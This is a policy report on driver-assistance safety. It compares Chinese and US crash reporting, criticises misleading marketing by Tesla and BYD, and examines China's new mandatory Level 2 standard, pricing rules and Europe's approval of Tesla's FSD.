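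Even with a crash count, a comparison with ordinary driving would be misleading, because owners choose when to switch the system on. Gasgoo found drivers on owners' forums who hesitate to use it at night, in fog or among scooters. Suppose that people crash 0.5 times per million kilometers on easy roads and twice on hard ones, and that assistance makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of assisted driving is on easy roads and other driving is split evenly, assisted driving will show 0.65 crashes per million kilometers and other driving 1.25, so the system would seem to roughly halve the risk. A fair comparison needs figures by type of road, weather and software version, which only carmakers have.

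### Crash reporting in the United States

The American system is nearly the opposite, with public crash reports but no figures for kilometers driven. Under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, NHTSA requires named companies to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems. The current version, in effect since 16 June 2025, covers crashes in which someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies must report within five days of hearing about a crash, even if it is only alleged. Until 2025, NHTSA also required reports of Level 2 crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed.

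A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This matters because drivers often grab the wheel at the last moment, as the driver at Tongling did. The Chinese annex refers only to accidents while the system is "in use" and sets no such window, so a company could argue that a crash one second after a takeover does not count.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
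| Deadline | 48 hours after the accident, 24 for casualties or major social impact | 5 days after the company hears of it |
| Distance driven with the system on | every quarter | not collected |
| Cause | the company's own analysis, with data and video | a short account by the company |
| Who sees the reports | the ministry and SAMR | NHTSA, and the public every month with some parts blacked out |

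NHTSA acknowledges limits in its crash data. A carmaker with more cars on the road will have more crashes, and the agency does not ask for fleet sizes or mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a company whose cars send it data learns of more crashes, and so reports more, than one that relies on customer complaints. In May 2026 the agency rejected requests to add mileage to the reports and have outsiders verify them. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the order is an early warning of possible defects and was never meant for comparing companies, and that verification would slow it down. Investigators can ask for mileage if a report looks worrying. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

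Tesla's reports show what the public can and can't learn from this reporting. The company reported 135 crashes in March 2026 and 236 in July, its highest monthly figure, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*. Without the mileage, outsiders can't tell whether the system got worse or people used it more. Four of the July crashes were fatal. In each, Tesla confirmed that its system had been on but withheld the three fields that NHTSA lets companies claim as business secrets: the account of what happened, the software version and whether the road was within the operating conditions. Lambert's outlet, Electrek, still identified one of the four by matching the remaining details to police and press reports. It was a collision in Maryland in which a Tesla turned left across the path of a motorcycle and three people died. A journalist in China would have no such list to start from.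 Secrecy can go further in Europe than in the United States, since the Dutch approval file for Tesla's system is sealed, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

This reporting takes little work. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year from 43 companies and estimates two hours for each, or roughly a year's work for four people across the whole industry. A carmaker with thin margins would save almost nothing by neglecting the forms. It could save more by cutting the data links and engineers it relies on to learn about crashes. China's technical guidelines at least oblige carmakers to monitor and investigate safety events. Under the American order, a carmaker that makes these cuts will improve its public record because it will learn of fewer crashes.

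## Honest claims about what a system can do

Crash reports go to regulators, and in China nobody has to publish them. Owners learn what their car can do mostly from advertisements, sales staff and the system's name on the screen. If these make a system sound more capable than it is, people may supervise it less closely, which would make the marketing a safety problem.

A claim can mislead in several ways:

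- A false statement contradicts the facts.
- A true but misleading statement leaves out something that would change the buyer's mind.
- A suggestive name asserts nothing but raises expectations.
- An unfair statistic compares groups that differ in more than the system.

### A promise, a long drive and a name

False statements are the easiest to check. In November 2025, Tesla said that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had committed to approving its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in 2026. RDW disputed this (Levin, 2025, *Tesla Claims Full Self-Driving Is Coming to Europe Soon. Regulators Say Nope*). Anyone could settle the matter by asking RDW what it had agreed to. RDW did approve the system the following April, but that doesn't show it had already committed to doing so when Tesla made its claim.

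When BYD launched God's Eye, its chairman, Wang Chuanfu, said that drivers would not have to give the car any commands for more than 1,000 kilometers on the motorway. TechNode summarized this as a 600-mile trip without driver intervention. The claim may well be true. One successful trip is enough to show that the car can do this, but buyers need to know how often it completes such a trip without intervention.

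Suppose the driver has to step in once every 1,000 kilometers on average, at random moments. A trip of 1,000 kilometers then has a 37% chance of passing without an intervention, so BYD could easily film one. For nine out of ten such trips to pass without one, the average would have to be about 9,500 kilometers. At that average, a million owners who each drive 10,000 kilometers a year with the system on would still have to step in about a million times a year. The claim that the system can drive 1,000 kilometers without an intervention is true in both cases, but a buyer would be wrong to conclude that the driver can stop watching.

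The name "God's Eye" suggests a system that sees everything. The version in the Seagull has no lidar, and the car passed one of its four motorway runs in Dongchedi's test. A name can't be proven false, so researchers would have to ask people what they expect from a car with that name to find out whether it misleads them. Nobody seems to have published such a study of "God's Eye".

### Why a free feature invites bigger claims

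Before 2025, a Chinese carmaker could stand out by offering motorway navigation or by charging less for it than its rivals. Neither works well once the market leader includes the feature in its cheapest car. Companies can still compete on quality. Buyers can't see how well a system handles rare dangers, but they can compare claims, and a bold claim costs far less than the validation needed to support it. If one company advertises 1,000 kilometers without an intervention, a rival that tells customers to watch the road every second seems to have a worse system, even if the two are equally good.

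Since owners soon notice everyday faults, exaggeration works best for situations that they rarely meet.

Tesla's case shows that companies can oversell without a price war. Regulators were already questioning the name "Autopilot" in 2016, when driver assistance was an expensive extra. Tesla still charges Dutch owners €99 a month for FSD, according to The Star's *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026), and at that price it has to convince people that the system is worth it. Giving the feature away probably adds to carmakers' existing temptation to oversell.

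### The meeting of 16 April 2025

Eighteen days after the Tongling crash, China's industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives, mostly from large carmakers. SMM's *MIIT* (2025) carries an English version of the ministry's short public statement. Reports from inside the meeting went much further. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) drew on a transcript that one attendee confirmed. Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025) cites two sources who confirmed the minutes circulating online. Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* includes further details from a person familiar with the discussion.

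| Subject | Public statement | Transcript or Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No exaggerated or false claims | No use of "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" (transcript) or "self-driving" (source) |
| Testing | Test driver assistance fully | No testing or improving of systems through updates to customers' cars without approval (transcript); no test events with customers before the product is final (source) |
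| Use | Make the system's limits and safety responses clear, and inform customers | Encourage drivers to keep their hands on the wheel; no automated parking with the driver outside the car (source) |

The public statement is official but so general that almost any company could say it complies. The leaked instructions are specific, but the ministry did not publish them as a rule, so outsiders can't check the exact wording or hold a company to it. Headlines about a "ban" on certain words made the legal position sound clearer than it was. A list of words also leaves gaps, since "God's Eye" contains none of the banned terms.

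ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) reports, from media accounts, limits on public testing. These limits affect validation as well as marketing. According to Bloomberg, Li Auto and Xpeng had invited thousands of users to try unfinished systems and help assess them. Such events are good publicity and put other road users at risk, but they also let a carmaker study ordinary drivers, which validation requires. A trial with a trained supervisor in the passenger seat would keep most of that benefit at much less risk.

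#### What a false claim could cost

Two days before the meeting, China's police reminded carmakers of the existing penalties for false advertising. According to Bloomberg, a company could face a fine of five to ten times the cost of the advertisement, and its executives could face up to two years in prison.

Because the fine depends on the cost of the advertisement, a company can profit from a cheap video even after paying the fine. If a video costs 500,000 yuan and helps sell 100,000 cars, the maximum fine is 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan a car. Prison is a much stronger deterrent if executives believe prosecutors would seek it.

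According to IT Home's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other departments* (2025), the draft notice of August 2025 would also forbid companies from implying to consumers that assisted driving can count as autonomous driving. Such a ban could cover names and images as well as words. No fine or prosecution of a carmaker for overselling driver assistance seems to have become widely known since the meeting, so it is hard to tell how seriously companies take the threat.

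### Tesla changes its names

In China, Tesla first used a literal translation of "Full Self-Driving". In March 2025 it switched to a name Bloomberg translates as "Advanced Driver Assistance Function". ArenaEV readers were discussing the change on 26 March, three days before the Tongling crash, so neither the crash nor the April meeting can have caused it. In May 2026 Tesla changed the Chinese name again, to "Tesla Assisted Driving", which Electrek (2026) called more truthful.

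#### California

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to advertising that described trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. It said Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still cannot.

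Two years later, administrative judge Juliet Cox found that Tesla had "misrepresented the level of automation" in its cars (Mexico Business News, *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads*). She placed the name "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). Her finding means that a company can break California law by using an ambiguous name, even if the name isn't false.

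Cox recommended suspending Tesla's licenses for 30 days. The DMV adopted her decision on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, permanently staying the suspension of the manufacturing license and giving Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026 it announced that Tesla had done so in its California marketing and would keep its licenses, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". Yeslak, a vendor's blog, reports that Tesla is contesting the regulators' findings in court, and there seems to be no ruling yet.

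Soon afterwards, a Tesla software update replaced "Autopilot" on the car's screen with "Self-Driving", according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. If anything, the new label implies greater capability than the one the judge objected to.

#### Europe

In 2016, Germany asked Tesla to stop using the name "Autopilot", but Tesla kept using it. Reuters (2016) reported that RDW had also discussed the name but didn't know whether it would make the same request.

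Ten years later Germany had more leverage, because Tesla wanted its vote for approval across the European Union. On 6 October 2026 the German transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading and announced that Tesla had offered to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" instead, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Within three days Tesla had changed the name on its websites in several European countries but not on its American site, according to The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026). In November, RDW approved the new name for the car's display, the manual and all other information for drivers. The European vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

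A polite request in 2016 had no effect, and the California case took more than two years to remove one word from advertisements. Germany got a clear name on every screen within weeks of its talks with Tesla because it could withhold something the company wanted.

### What a name does to drivers

In 2019 IIHS published a survey in which about 2,000 drivers answered questions about five Level 2 systems identified only by name. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, including "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist", the share was 33% or less. However, "Autopilot" was already famous, so some of these people were probably thinking of news reports and videos as well as the name.

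The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, avoided this problem by using invented names in an experiment. It briefed 90 people on the same system before they tried it. One group was told it was called "AutonoDrive" and heard mostly about what it could do. The other was told it was called "DriveAssist" and heard mostly about its limits. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system and was more willing to eat or use a phone while it was on. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the effect of the name alone can't be determined. In a showroom, though, a grand name and an enthusiastic salesperson usually come together too.

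Both studies measured expectations, not crashes. After fifty uneventful trips, an owner's experience probably matters more than the label on the screen, so a new name may help most in the first weeks.

### Seven times farther between crashes

After the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators in a slide deck that cars with FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver. Reuters obtained the slides through public records requests, in an investigation summarized in EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026). Ten of the eleven traffic safety researchers Reuters consulted called the underlying comparisons unrealistic.

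The ratio may be arithmetically correct and still be weak evidence about FSD, because the two groups differ in at least three other ways. Owners choose where to switch the system on, and in the earlier example of easy and hard roads, this choice alone made assisted driving look 1.9 times safer. The average for American drivers also includes teenagers and drunk drivers, who are probably rarer among people who buy a new Tesla and pay for FSD. The average American car is more than ten years old, and cars that age often lack automatic emergency braking, which alone roughly halves rear-end crashes.

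The table adjusts for these differences one at a time. The adjustments for drivers and cars are invented, like the road example, and are meant only to show how quickly the advantage could shrink.

| Adjustment | Advantage left |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 times |
| Easier roads (1.9 times fewer crashes) | 3.7 times |
| More careful drivers (40% fewer crashes) | 2.2 times |
| Newer, better-equipped cars (35% fewer crashes) | 1.4 times |

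FSD's apparent advantage would disappear if the adjustments were slightly larger, but a real advantage would remain if they were smaller. The effect of roads may be smaller for a system that people also use in cities. The comparison doesn't show which case is correct. Even a correct figure would measure the system with a person watching the road, so it would not show how well the car drives alone.

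A fairer test would compare the same car model on the same kinds of road with FSD on and off. Better still, Tesla could make FSD available to randomly chosen owners for a few months and compare all their driving, assisted or not, with that of owners who had to wait. That would remove the effect of owners choosing when to use FSD.

EVWire defended Tesla by saying that RDW had run its own tests and did not rely on marketing figures. This is a fair defense of the approval, but it doesn't make the comparison valid. Dutch News' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* reported that the Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament the figures were open to doubt but had played no part in RDW's assessment.

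### From "safer than" to "at least as safe as"

When RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026, it wrote that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". On 16 April, the European Transport Safety Council questioned RDW's statements in a letter, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). In June, after the parliamentary debate, RDW wrote in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that the system was "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". RDW gave the same reason and did not mention the change in wording.

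The two phrases require different evidence. "Safer than" means a lower crash rate than other systems, while "at least as safe as" also allows an equal one. The June version is therefore easier to defend, but RDW's published account doesn't establish it either.

RDW tested the system for over 3,000 hours, made more than 1,000 test runs, and used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with FSD in Europe. It compared test vehicles that had the system with the newest Teslas that didn't. This is a much better comparison than the one in Tesla's slides, because the cars are of the same make and a similar age. But it covers only Teslas, and "other driver assistance systems" also include those of BMW and Ford, which RDW itself gives as examples. The people in the test vehicles may also have been more alert than ordinary owners. RDW has not published the results, and cites commercial secrecy for some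 of what it withholds.

By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with the system "without any relevant incidents". At the average American death rate, there would probably be no deaths over that distance. Even a system five times as deadly would have had a 41% chance of causing none. RDW does not define a relevant incident, so it is unclear whether the statement also rules out minor crashes.

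The remaining argument, from driver monitoring, is plausible because the Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia showed how much lenient monitoring can miss. But a system that does more of the driving may also make people relax more, and only crash data can show whether that outweighs the benefit of monitoring.

RDW kept another sentence almost unchanged, which says that correct use of driver assistance makes a positive contribution to road safety. That claim is limited to correct use. A driver who supervises perfectly will catch the system's mistakes, but road safety also depends on drivers who supervise imperfectly.

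### BYD's parking pledge

A careless company can copy a careful company's advertisements for free, but a warranty is harder to copy because it costs the company more if its product fails more often. Economists call such a warranty a costly signal. It could help buyers who can't judge a company's testing, since they can at least see which companies are willing to pay for failures.

Suppose two companies sell cars that park themselves 200 times a year, and an average scrape costs 3,000 yuan. The careful company's cars hit something once in 100,000 attempts, and the careless company's once in 5,000. A promise to pay for the damage costs the careful company 6 yuan per car per year and the careless company 120 yuan. If buyers will pay an extra 50 yuan for each year the promise covers, only the careful company gains by making it.

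In July 2025 BYD promised to cover losses from accidents during automated parking for owners of God's Eye cars in China. Owners could go to BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, so a claim would not raise their premiums. At the same time, BYD described the parking function as comparable to Level 4, and the promise to pay made that description more credible than a slogan would have been.

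The value of the pledge depends on how BYD handles disputes. If a driver touches the brake just before the car hits a pillar, someone has to decide whether the system was still parking the car, and BYD holds the data. The company does not appear to have published how many claims it has received, paid or refused. Such a pledge is also worth less from a company that may go bankrupt before the claims arrive, though BYD is unlikely to.

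The pledge covers parking, where speeds are low and most damage is cheap to repair, but not the motorway driving that BYD advertised at the launch. A motorway pledge would reveal much more about safety but would be far more expensive. Suppose a system has one serious crash per 100 million kilometers and each crash costs the company 5 million yuan. An owner who drives 10,000 kilometers a year with assistance on would then cost the company an average of 500 yuan a year. At the industry's December 2025 profit margin, that would use up the profit on a 100,000-yuan car in less than four years. A careful company in a price war may therefore be unable to afford the one pledge that would distinguish it from a careless rival.

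## China's mandatory standard and its rules against below-cost pricing

When careful carmakers can't afford to prove to buyers that they are careful, a government can set minimum requirements for all carmakers. China introduced two in 2026, one for price and one for safety. In February its market regulator, SAMR, warned carmakers not to sell below cost to drive out rivals. In June it approved the country's first mandatory safety standard for combined driver assistance, GB 47955-2026. The standard applies directly to safety work, while the price minimum protects that work only if carmakers spend the extra money on it.

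### Three classes of system

The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, as 每日经济新闻's *智能网联汽车组合驾驶辅助强制国标正式发布，明年1月实施* (2026) reported. According to 人民网, the website of the People's Daily, China needed it because systems varied widely in quality, their limits were unclear and drivers often had accidents while misusing them. The standard has separate requirements for three classes:

- Basic single-lane systems keep the car in its lane.
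- Basic multi-lane systems also change lanes when the driver asks.
- Navigation-assisted systems can follow a route, and some handle junctions and roundabouts.

Most of the figures below come from the standards committee's note to the September 2025 draft, and some may have changed before the final version. The industry ministry's statement on the final standard, printed in 新京报, describes the same three classes and the same kinds of evidence.

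The draft allows basic systems to operate only on motorways and urban expressways, and it sets its strictest requirements for navigation assistance. The standard excludes automated parking, so it would not have covered the parking function that Xiaomi recalled in January 2025.

### Hands, eyes and a 30-minute ban

The draft borrows heavily from UN Regulation 171, the international rule for Level 2 systems. The table compares the draft's requirements for navigation assistance with that regulation and with Regulation 79, an older rule on steering.

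| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 171 | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning, hands off the wheel | within 15 s | within 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | same as Regulation 171 |
| Stronger warning, hands off | within 30 s of letting go | 10 s after the first warning | same as Regulation 171 |
| First warning, eyes off the road | none | within 5 s | within 5 s |
| Stronger warning, eyes off | none | 3 s later | 3 s later |
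| Order to take control at once | none | 5 s later | 5 s later |
| Hands-free driving on motorways | no | yes, up to 130 km/h | no |

If the driver ignores every warning, the car must start bringing itself to a stop. When the driver's eyes are off the road, it must do so within 23 seconds. At 116 km/h, the speed of the Xiaomi near Tongling, the car covers about 740 meters in that time, including 161 meters before the first warning. These limits can interrupt a long distraction, but they don't prevent glances of two or three seconds, which were enough to cause crashes in the simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens.

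The committee's note doesn't specify how long a driver has to look at the road before the five-second count restarts. If a fifth of a second is enough, as it was in Ford's system, the driver could read messages for most of a trip without a warning.

The draft deals better with another weakness that the NTSB criticized in Ford's system, because it does not let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit automatically by a fixed amount. The draft also blocks driver assistance for at least 30 minutes if the car has once had to stop itself because the driver was not paying attention, has twice ordered the driver to take control, or has given three of the stronger warnings within half an hour. This block applies to basic systems too, and the newest version of Regulation 171 has a similar one.

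Making such rules mandatory removes the commercial reason for lenient monitoring, because no carmaker loses sales by being strict if every car has to give the same warnings. Carmakers may also have to install a good deal of new equipment. According to 興業研究, a Chinese research firm, 18% of new passenger cars had a driver monitoring system in 2024, while 51% had Level 2. Even if all those systems were in Level 2 cars, almost two thirds of Level 2 cars would have had none. These figures predate BYD's announcement, so free navigation assistance can't have caused the gap.

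The training rules look weaker. Each time the driver starts the car, it must check, for instance by face, fingerprint or account login, that this person has completed training. At least every 30 days, the driver must also confirm having read the instructions with two separate actions, such as a long press and a double tap, but these are poor evidence that the driver has understood them. Regulation 171 requires such confirmation only where the system initiates lane changes itself.

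### What the tests can detect

The draft contains 46 track tests, with scenarios that include an overturned vehicle, roadworks and a car ahead that swerves away. A system that works at night must repeat 16 of them in the dark. Most of the tests take place at the highest speed the driver can set, so a company can't pass them at 80 km/h and advertise a system that runs at 120 km/h. Another 22 scenarios check how the system copes with its known limits. In one, roadworks divert traffic at night, much as they did near Tongling.

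The car gets one run per track test, which was also the weakness of Dongchedi's test, but passing all the tests is stronger evidence than passing one. If the results are independent, a car that fails each kind of test one time in ten has less than a 1% chance of passing 46 in a row, while a car that fails one time in 100 has a 63% chance. The tests can therefore detect a poor system but can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one. Because the draft is public, engineers can also practice these exact scenarios, which will make their system look better than it is.

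The road test lasts 72 hours on motorways and expressways, plus another 72 in cities if the system works there. At an average of 100 km/h, the motorway part covers 7,200 kilometers. By the rule of three, completing it without a dangerous mistake shows only that the car makes fewer than about one per 2,400 kilometers. A system that averages one every 10,000 kilometers has a 49% chance of passing the motorway part.

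Evidence about rarer failures has to come from documents. The carmaker submits summaries of its hazard analysis, its criteria for acceptable risk and its validation results, and keeps the detailed files ready for inspection. If it relies on simulation, the laboratory assesses whether the simulator is credible. According to Validas' *China makes ISO 26262 mandatory for L2 vehicles*, the final standard, unlike Regulation 171, also makes the functional safety standard ISO 26262 compulsory for Level 2. Validas sells help with compliance, so it gains if companies take this seriously. The documents are the most valuable part of the evidence, but they are also where the laboratory depends most on the carmaker, which itself declares that they match the real product.

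Carmakers helped write these rules. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists Huawei's affiliate Yinwang, Xiaomi, BYD and Tesla among the drafters. Six companies supplied cars for trial runs, and the committee then adjusted some test scenarios. Its note doesn't record whether the changes made them easier. Regulators need engineers who know what is feasible, but those engineers' employers have an interest in tests their current cars can pass.

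### A year or two of delay

The draft gave carmakers time to adapt.

| | All requirements except data recording | Data recording as well |
|---|---|---|
| Models that apply for approval from 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Models approved earlier | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The committee estimated that software changes take three months to a year and new hardware, such as a data recorder, about two years.

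The final version probably kept these delays. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* reports that the April 2026 version still gave new models 13 months and already approved models 25 months to comply fully. The ministry's statement on the final version mentions only the start date, but Internet Info Agency's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026) describes the introduction as phased.

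If so, a carmaker can gain a year by getting a model approved before the end of 2026, and the cheap cars that received God's Eye in 2025 can stay on sale unchanged until the end of 2027. The schedule also excludes the 61 million cars that already had driver assistance by August, because it applies only to models a company wants to sell.

The late start for data recording is a pity. Unlike either UN regulation, the draft requires a recorder that survives crashes and stores specified data. After a crash like Tongling, investigators would have the data the standard requires, instead of whatever the carmaker had chosen to store.

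### What carmakers could still cut

A company that fails the tests can't sell the model, which is a far stronger threat than the fines for hiding a defect. In the earlier example, a small carmaker with a margin of 1,800 yuan could save 5,000 yuan a car by skipping validation, and it would take a 13.9% yearly chance of discovery to deter it. If the standard requires 3,000 yuan's worth of that work, the company can save only 2,000 yuan, and a 5.6% chance is enough to deter it.

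But the standard protects only the safety work that its tests and inspections can check. Suppose a company has 100 validation engineers, with 40 working on situations like those in the official tests and 60 on other risks. If passing the tests takes 20 more engineers, the company may move them from the other work during a price war instead of hiring. Its cars would then get better at situations in the tests, such as avoiding overturned trucks, but perhaps worse at handling risks the standard doesn't cover.

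Regulators can add tests in response, but only slowly. Work on this standard began in January 2024 and took two and a half years, during which carmakers changed their software many times. The documents ought to cover whatever the track tests miss, so their value depends heavily on whether laboratories read them critically or just check that they exist.

Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) predicts that the standard will stop companies from competing on claims that nobody had to verify, such as "L2.9" or the number of cities a system covers. That seems too optimistic. Passing shows only that a system meets the minimum, so companies can still boast about how far they exceed it.

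### Emergency braking and the driver's liability

GB 39901-2025, a separate standard for emergency braking, covers the equipment with the best evidence of benefit. SESEC reports that passenger cars must brake for vehicles at 10 to 80 km/h, and for pedestrians, bicycles and motorized two-wheelers at 20 to 60 km/h. The standard increases typical test scenarios from three to six and tests for false braking from two to five. New models must comply from 2028 and existing ones from 2029, but protection for riders of motorized two-wheelers becomes compulsory only in 2030, which is late for cities with many scooters.

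The required speeds and targets would not have helped at Tongling, where a car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. The draft standard for driver assistance would help more in a case like this, because its tests include roadworks at the system's top speed, and emergency braking may help the car pass them. The draft also requires any car with combined driver assistance to have emergency braking and lane keeping. If the final version keeps this rule, carmakers will no longer be able to give away navigation assistance in a car without emergency braking.

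Liability law will add much less pressure at Level 2. In February 2026, China's highest court made clear that drivers who switch on driver assistance remain responsible for safety, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻. The case involved a drunk man who had turned the system on and gone to sleep in the passenger seat.

A draft traffic law, which the cabinet sent to the legislature on 25 August 2026, would keep this rule but change who is responsible during automated driving. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations while an autonomous function is on, and would have to provide evidence if it claimed the function was not involved. A car in driver-assistance mode would still count as a conventional vehicle.

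Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that they don't fully settle compensation, product liability or what happens while control passes between car and driver. An expert quoted in Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* raised the case of a system that switches itself off moments before a crash. These gaps matter most for Level 3. At Level 2, the draft doesn't change carmakers' incentive to test, and it might encourage them to keep selling very capable systems as driver assistance, since that label leaves the responsibility with the customer.

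### A minimum price

SAMR's pricing rules were part of a wider campaign against what Chinese officials call "involution", exhausting competition that benefits nobody. *New rules on pricing to stabilize nation's market* (Cao, 2025) lists earlier steps: in March 2025 the manufacturers' association asked carmakers to stop publishing weekly sales rankings, and in June the government introduced rules on paying suppliers on time. More than ten large carmakers, including BYD, pledged support within a week of the draft pricing rules in December.

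The final text, SAMR's *汽车行业价格行为合规指南* (2026), took effect on 11 February 2026. It warns of "major legal risks" if a carmaker sells below its production cost to squeeze out competitors or monopolize the market. Discounts, subsidies and extra goods count if they push the real price below cost, as does supplying a higher-grade product as a lower-grade one. Lawful price cuts to clear excess stock are exempt.

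The condition about squeezing out competitors makes the rule hard to enforce. A carmaker that loses money on every car can argue that it is matching its rivals' prices or trying to keep a factory open. The guidelines contain no penalties of their own and rely on existing price laws. There seems to be no widely known case of SAMR punishing a carmaker under the guidelines.

The pricing rules also forbid carmakers to fix prices together, so companies that want to charge for driver assistance again can't agree to do so. A company also can't easily give the feature away now and charge for it later, because it has to tell buyers at the time of sale about any free period and the price afterwards. If it doesn't, it has to pay for years of monitoring and updates out of the original price.

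#### Does testing count as a cost?

The guidelines define production cost as manufacturing cost plus administrative, financial and selling expenses. They don't mention research and development, which includes most validation. Chinese companies reported R&D spending under administrative expenses until 2018 and have since reported it on a separate line, so it is unclear whether it counts as a production cost.

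Suppose a small carmaker spends 95,000 yuan on each car, plus 5,000 on validation. If validation doesn't count as a cost, the company may sell the car for 96,000 yuan, a loss of 4,000, even if it aims to drive out a rival. If validation counts, the company must charge at least 100,000 yuan, but a competitor that skips validation and has otherwise equal costs may charge 95,000. Including validation would therefore reward companies for testing less, because the minimum price depends on what each company spends, not on what it should spend.

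It would also favor large carmakers. A company that sells 4 million cars spends 125 yuan a car on the same validation, so its minimum price would be 95,125 yuan. Yale Zhang, of the consultancy Automotive Foresight, told Cao that below-cost pricing needs a clearer definition because costs differ with a company's size.

The rule applies to the price of the whole car, so a free feature is lawful as long as that price covers all the costs counted under the rule, including the feature's sensors. The guidelines would probably not have stopped BYD, which was profitable, from adding God's Eye at no extra charge. The guidelines also cover parts makers, so a supplier that sold its driver-assistance system to carmakers below cost to drive out other suppliers would run a greater risk of breaking them.

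#### Prices and margins since then

Discounting had already eased somewhat, with Cao reporting price cuts on 173 models in the first eleven months of 2025, 45 fewer than a year earlier. But two weeks after the guidelines came out, Internet Info Agency (2026) found GAC Honda, GAC Toyota and Dongfeng Nissan still making large cuts, mostly to clear stock. One hybrid Honda Accord was advertised at 100,000 yuan off, with many conditions. These stock-clearing sales may well fall under the exemption.

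The industry's profit margin fell from 4.4% in the first ten months of 2025 to 3.2% in the same months of 2026. Materials became more expensive and demand was weak, so the fall doesn't show that the guidelines failed. Chan (2026), in *China rushes to stem price war in autos*, reports that passenger car sales had already fallen by 19.5% in January, before the rules took effect. Margins might have been even lower without the guidelines. But a rule against selling below cost can't guarantee a profit, because a company can obey it by selling exactly at cost.

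### Would carmakers spend more profit on safety?

One more percentage point of margin on a 100,000-yuan car is 1,000 yuan. For a company that sells 100,000 cars a year, that is 100 million yuan, or a fifth of the validation budget in the example. This would be enough to make a difference to validation, but the company could equally spend it on a new model, a larger screen or dividends.

Even if the company spent none of it on safety, the extra 1,000 yuan would lower the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating from 13.9% to 8.9%. A safety standard that enforces 3,000 yuan of the work would lower it further, to 5.6%.

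The evidence from real companies is mixed. Among the airlines Rose studied, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with roughly 1% fewer accidents. According to Cao, the Chinese dealers' association warned that selling cars below their purchase cost may lead to poorer service and after-sales support, though its members have an interest in higher prices. Ford, however, charged for hands-free driving and still monitored drivers leniently.

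Wolitzky's model suggests that a minimum price would improve safety most if buyers could also compare how safe the systems are. Without good public safety ratings, carmakers that can't undercut each other might spend the extra money on functions that impress people on a test drive.

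## Type approval and consumer ratings in Europe

Europe has public safety ratings, and its authorities examine driver-assistance systems before companies can sell them. The best-documented examination is of Tesla's FSD, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. FSD is an expensive system, but its case is still a useful test of prior approval because the regulators came under heavy commercial pressure.

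### What Regulation 171 requires

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, is the international rule for approving Level 2 systems. It has to cover systems that work in very different ways, whereas the older Regulation 79 sets specific requirements for each function. The carmaker first declares what its system can do and where its limits are. The approval authority then audits the carmaker's documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. After approval, the carmaker has to monitor the system in use.

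How strictly a requirement applies depends on its wording. If the system "shall" do something, it must do so in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, occasional failures are acceptable when the circumstances explain them. If it "shall be designed to" do something, the authority mostly checks the design, because performance is hard to test directly. Detection range is defined strictly, as the distance at which the system can reliably recognize an object even after years of sensor wear.

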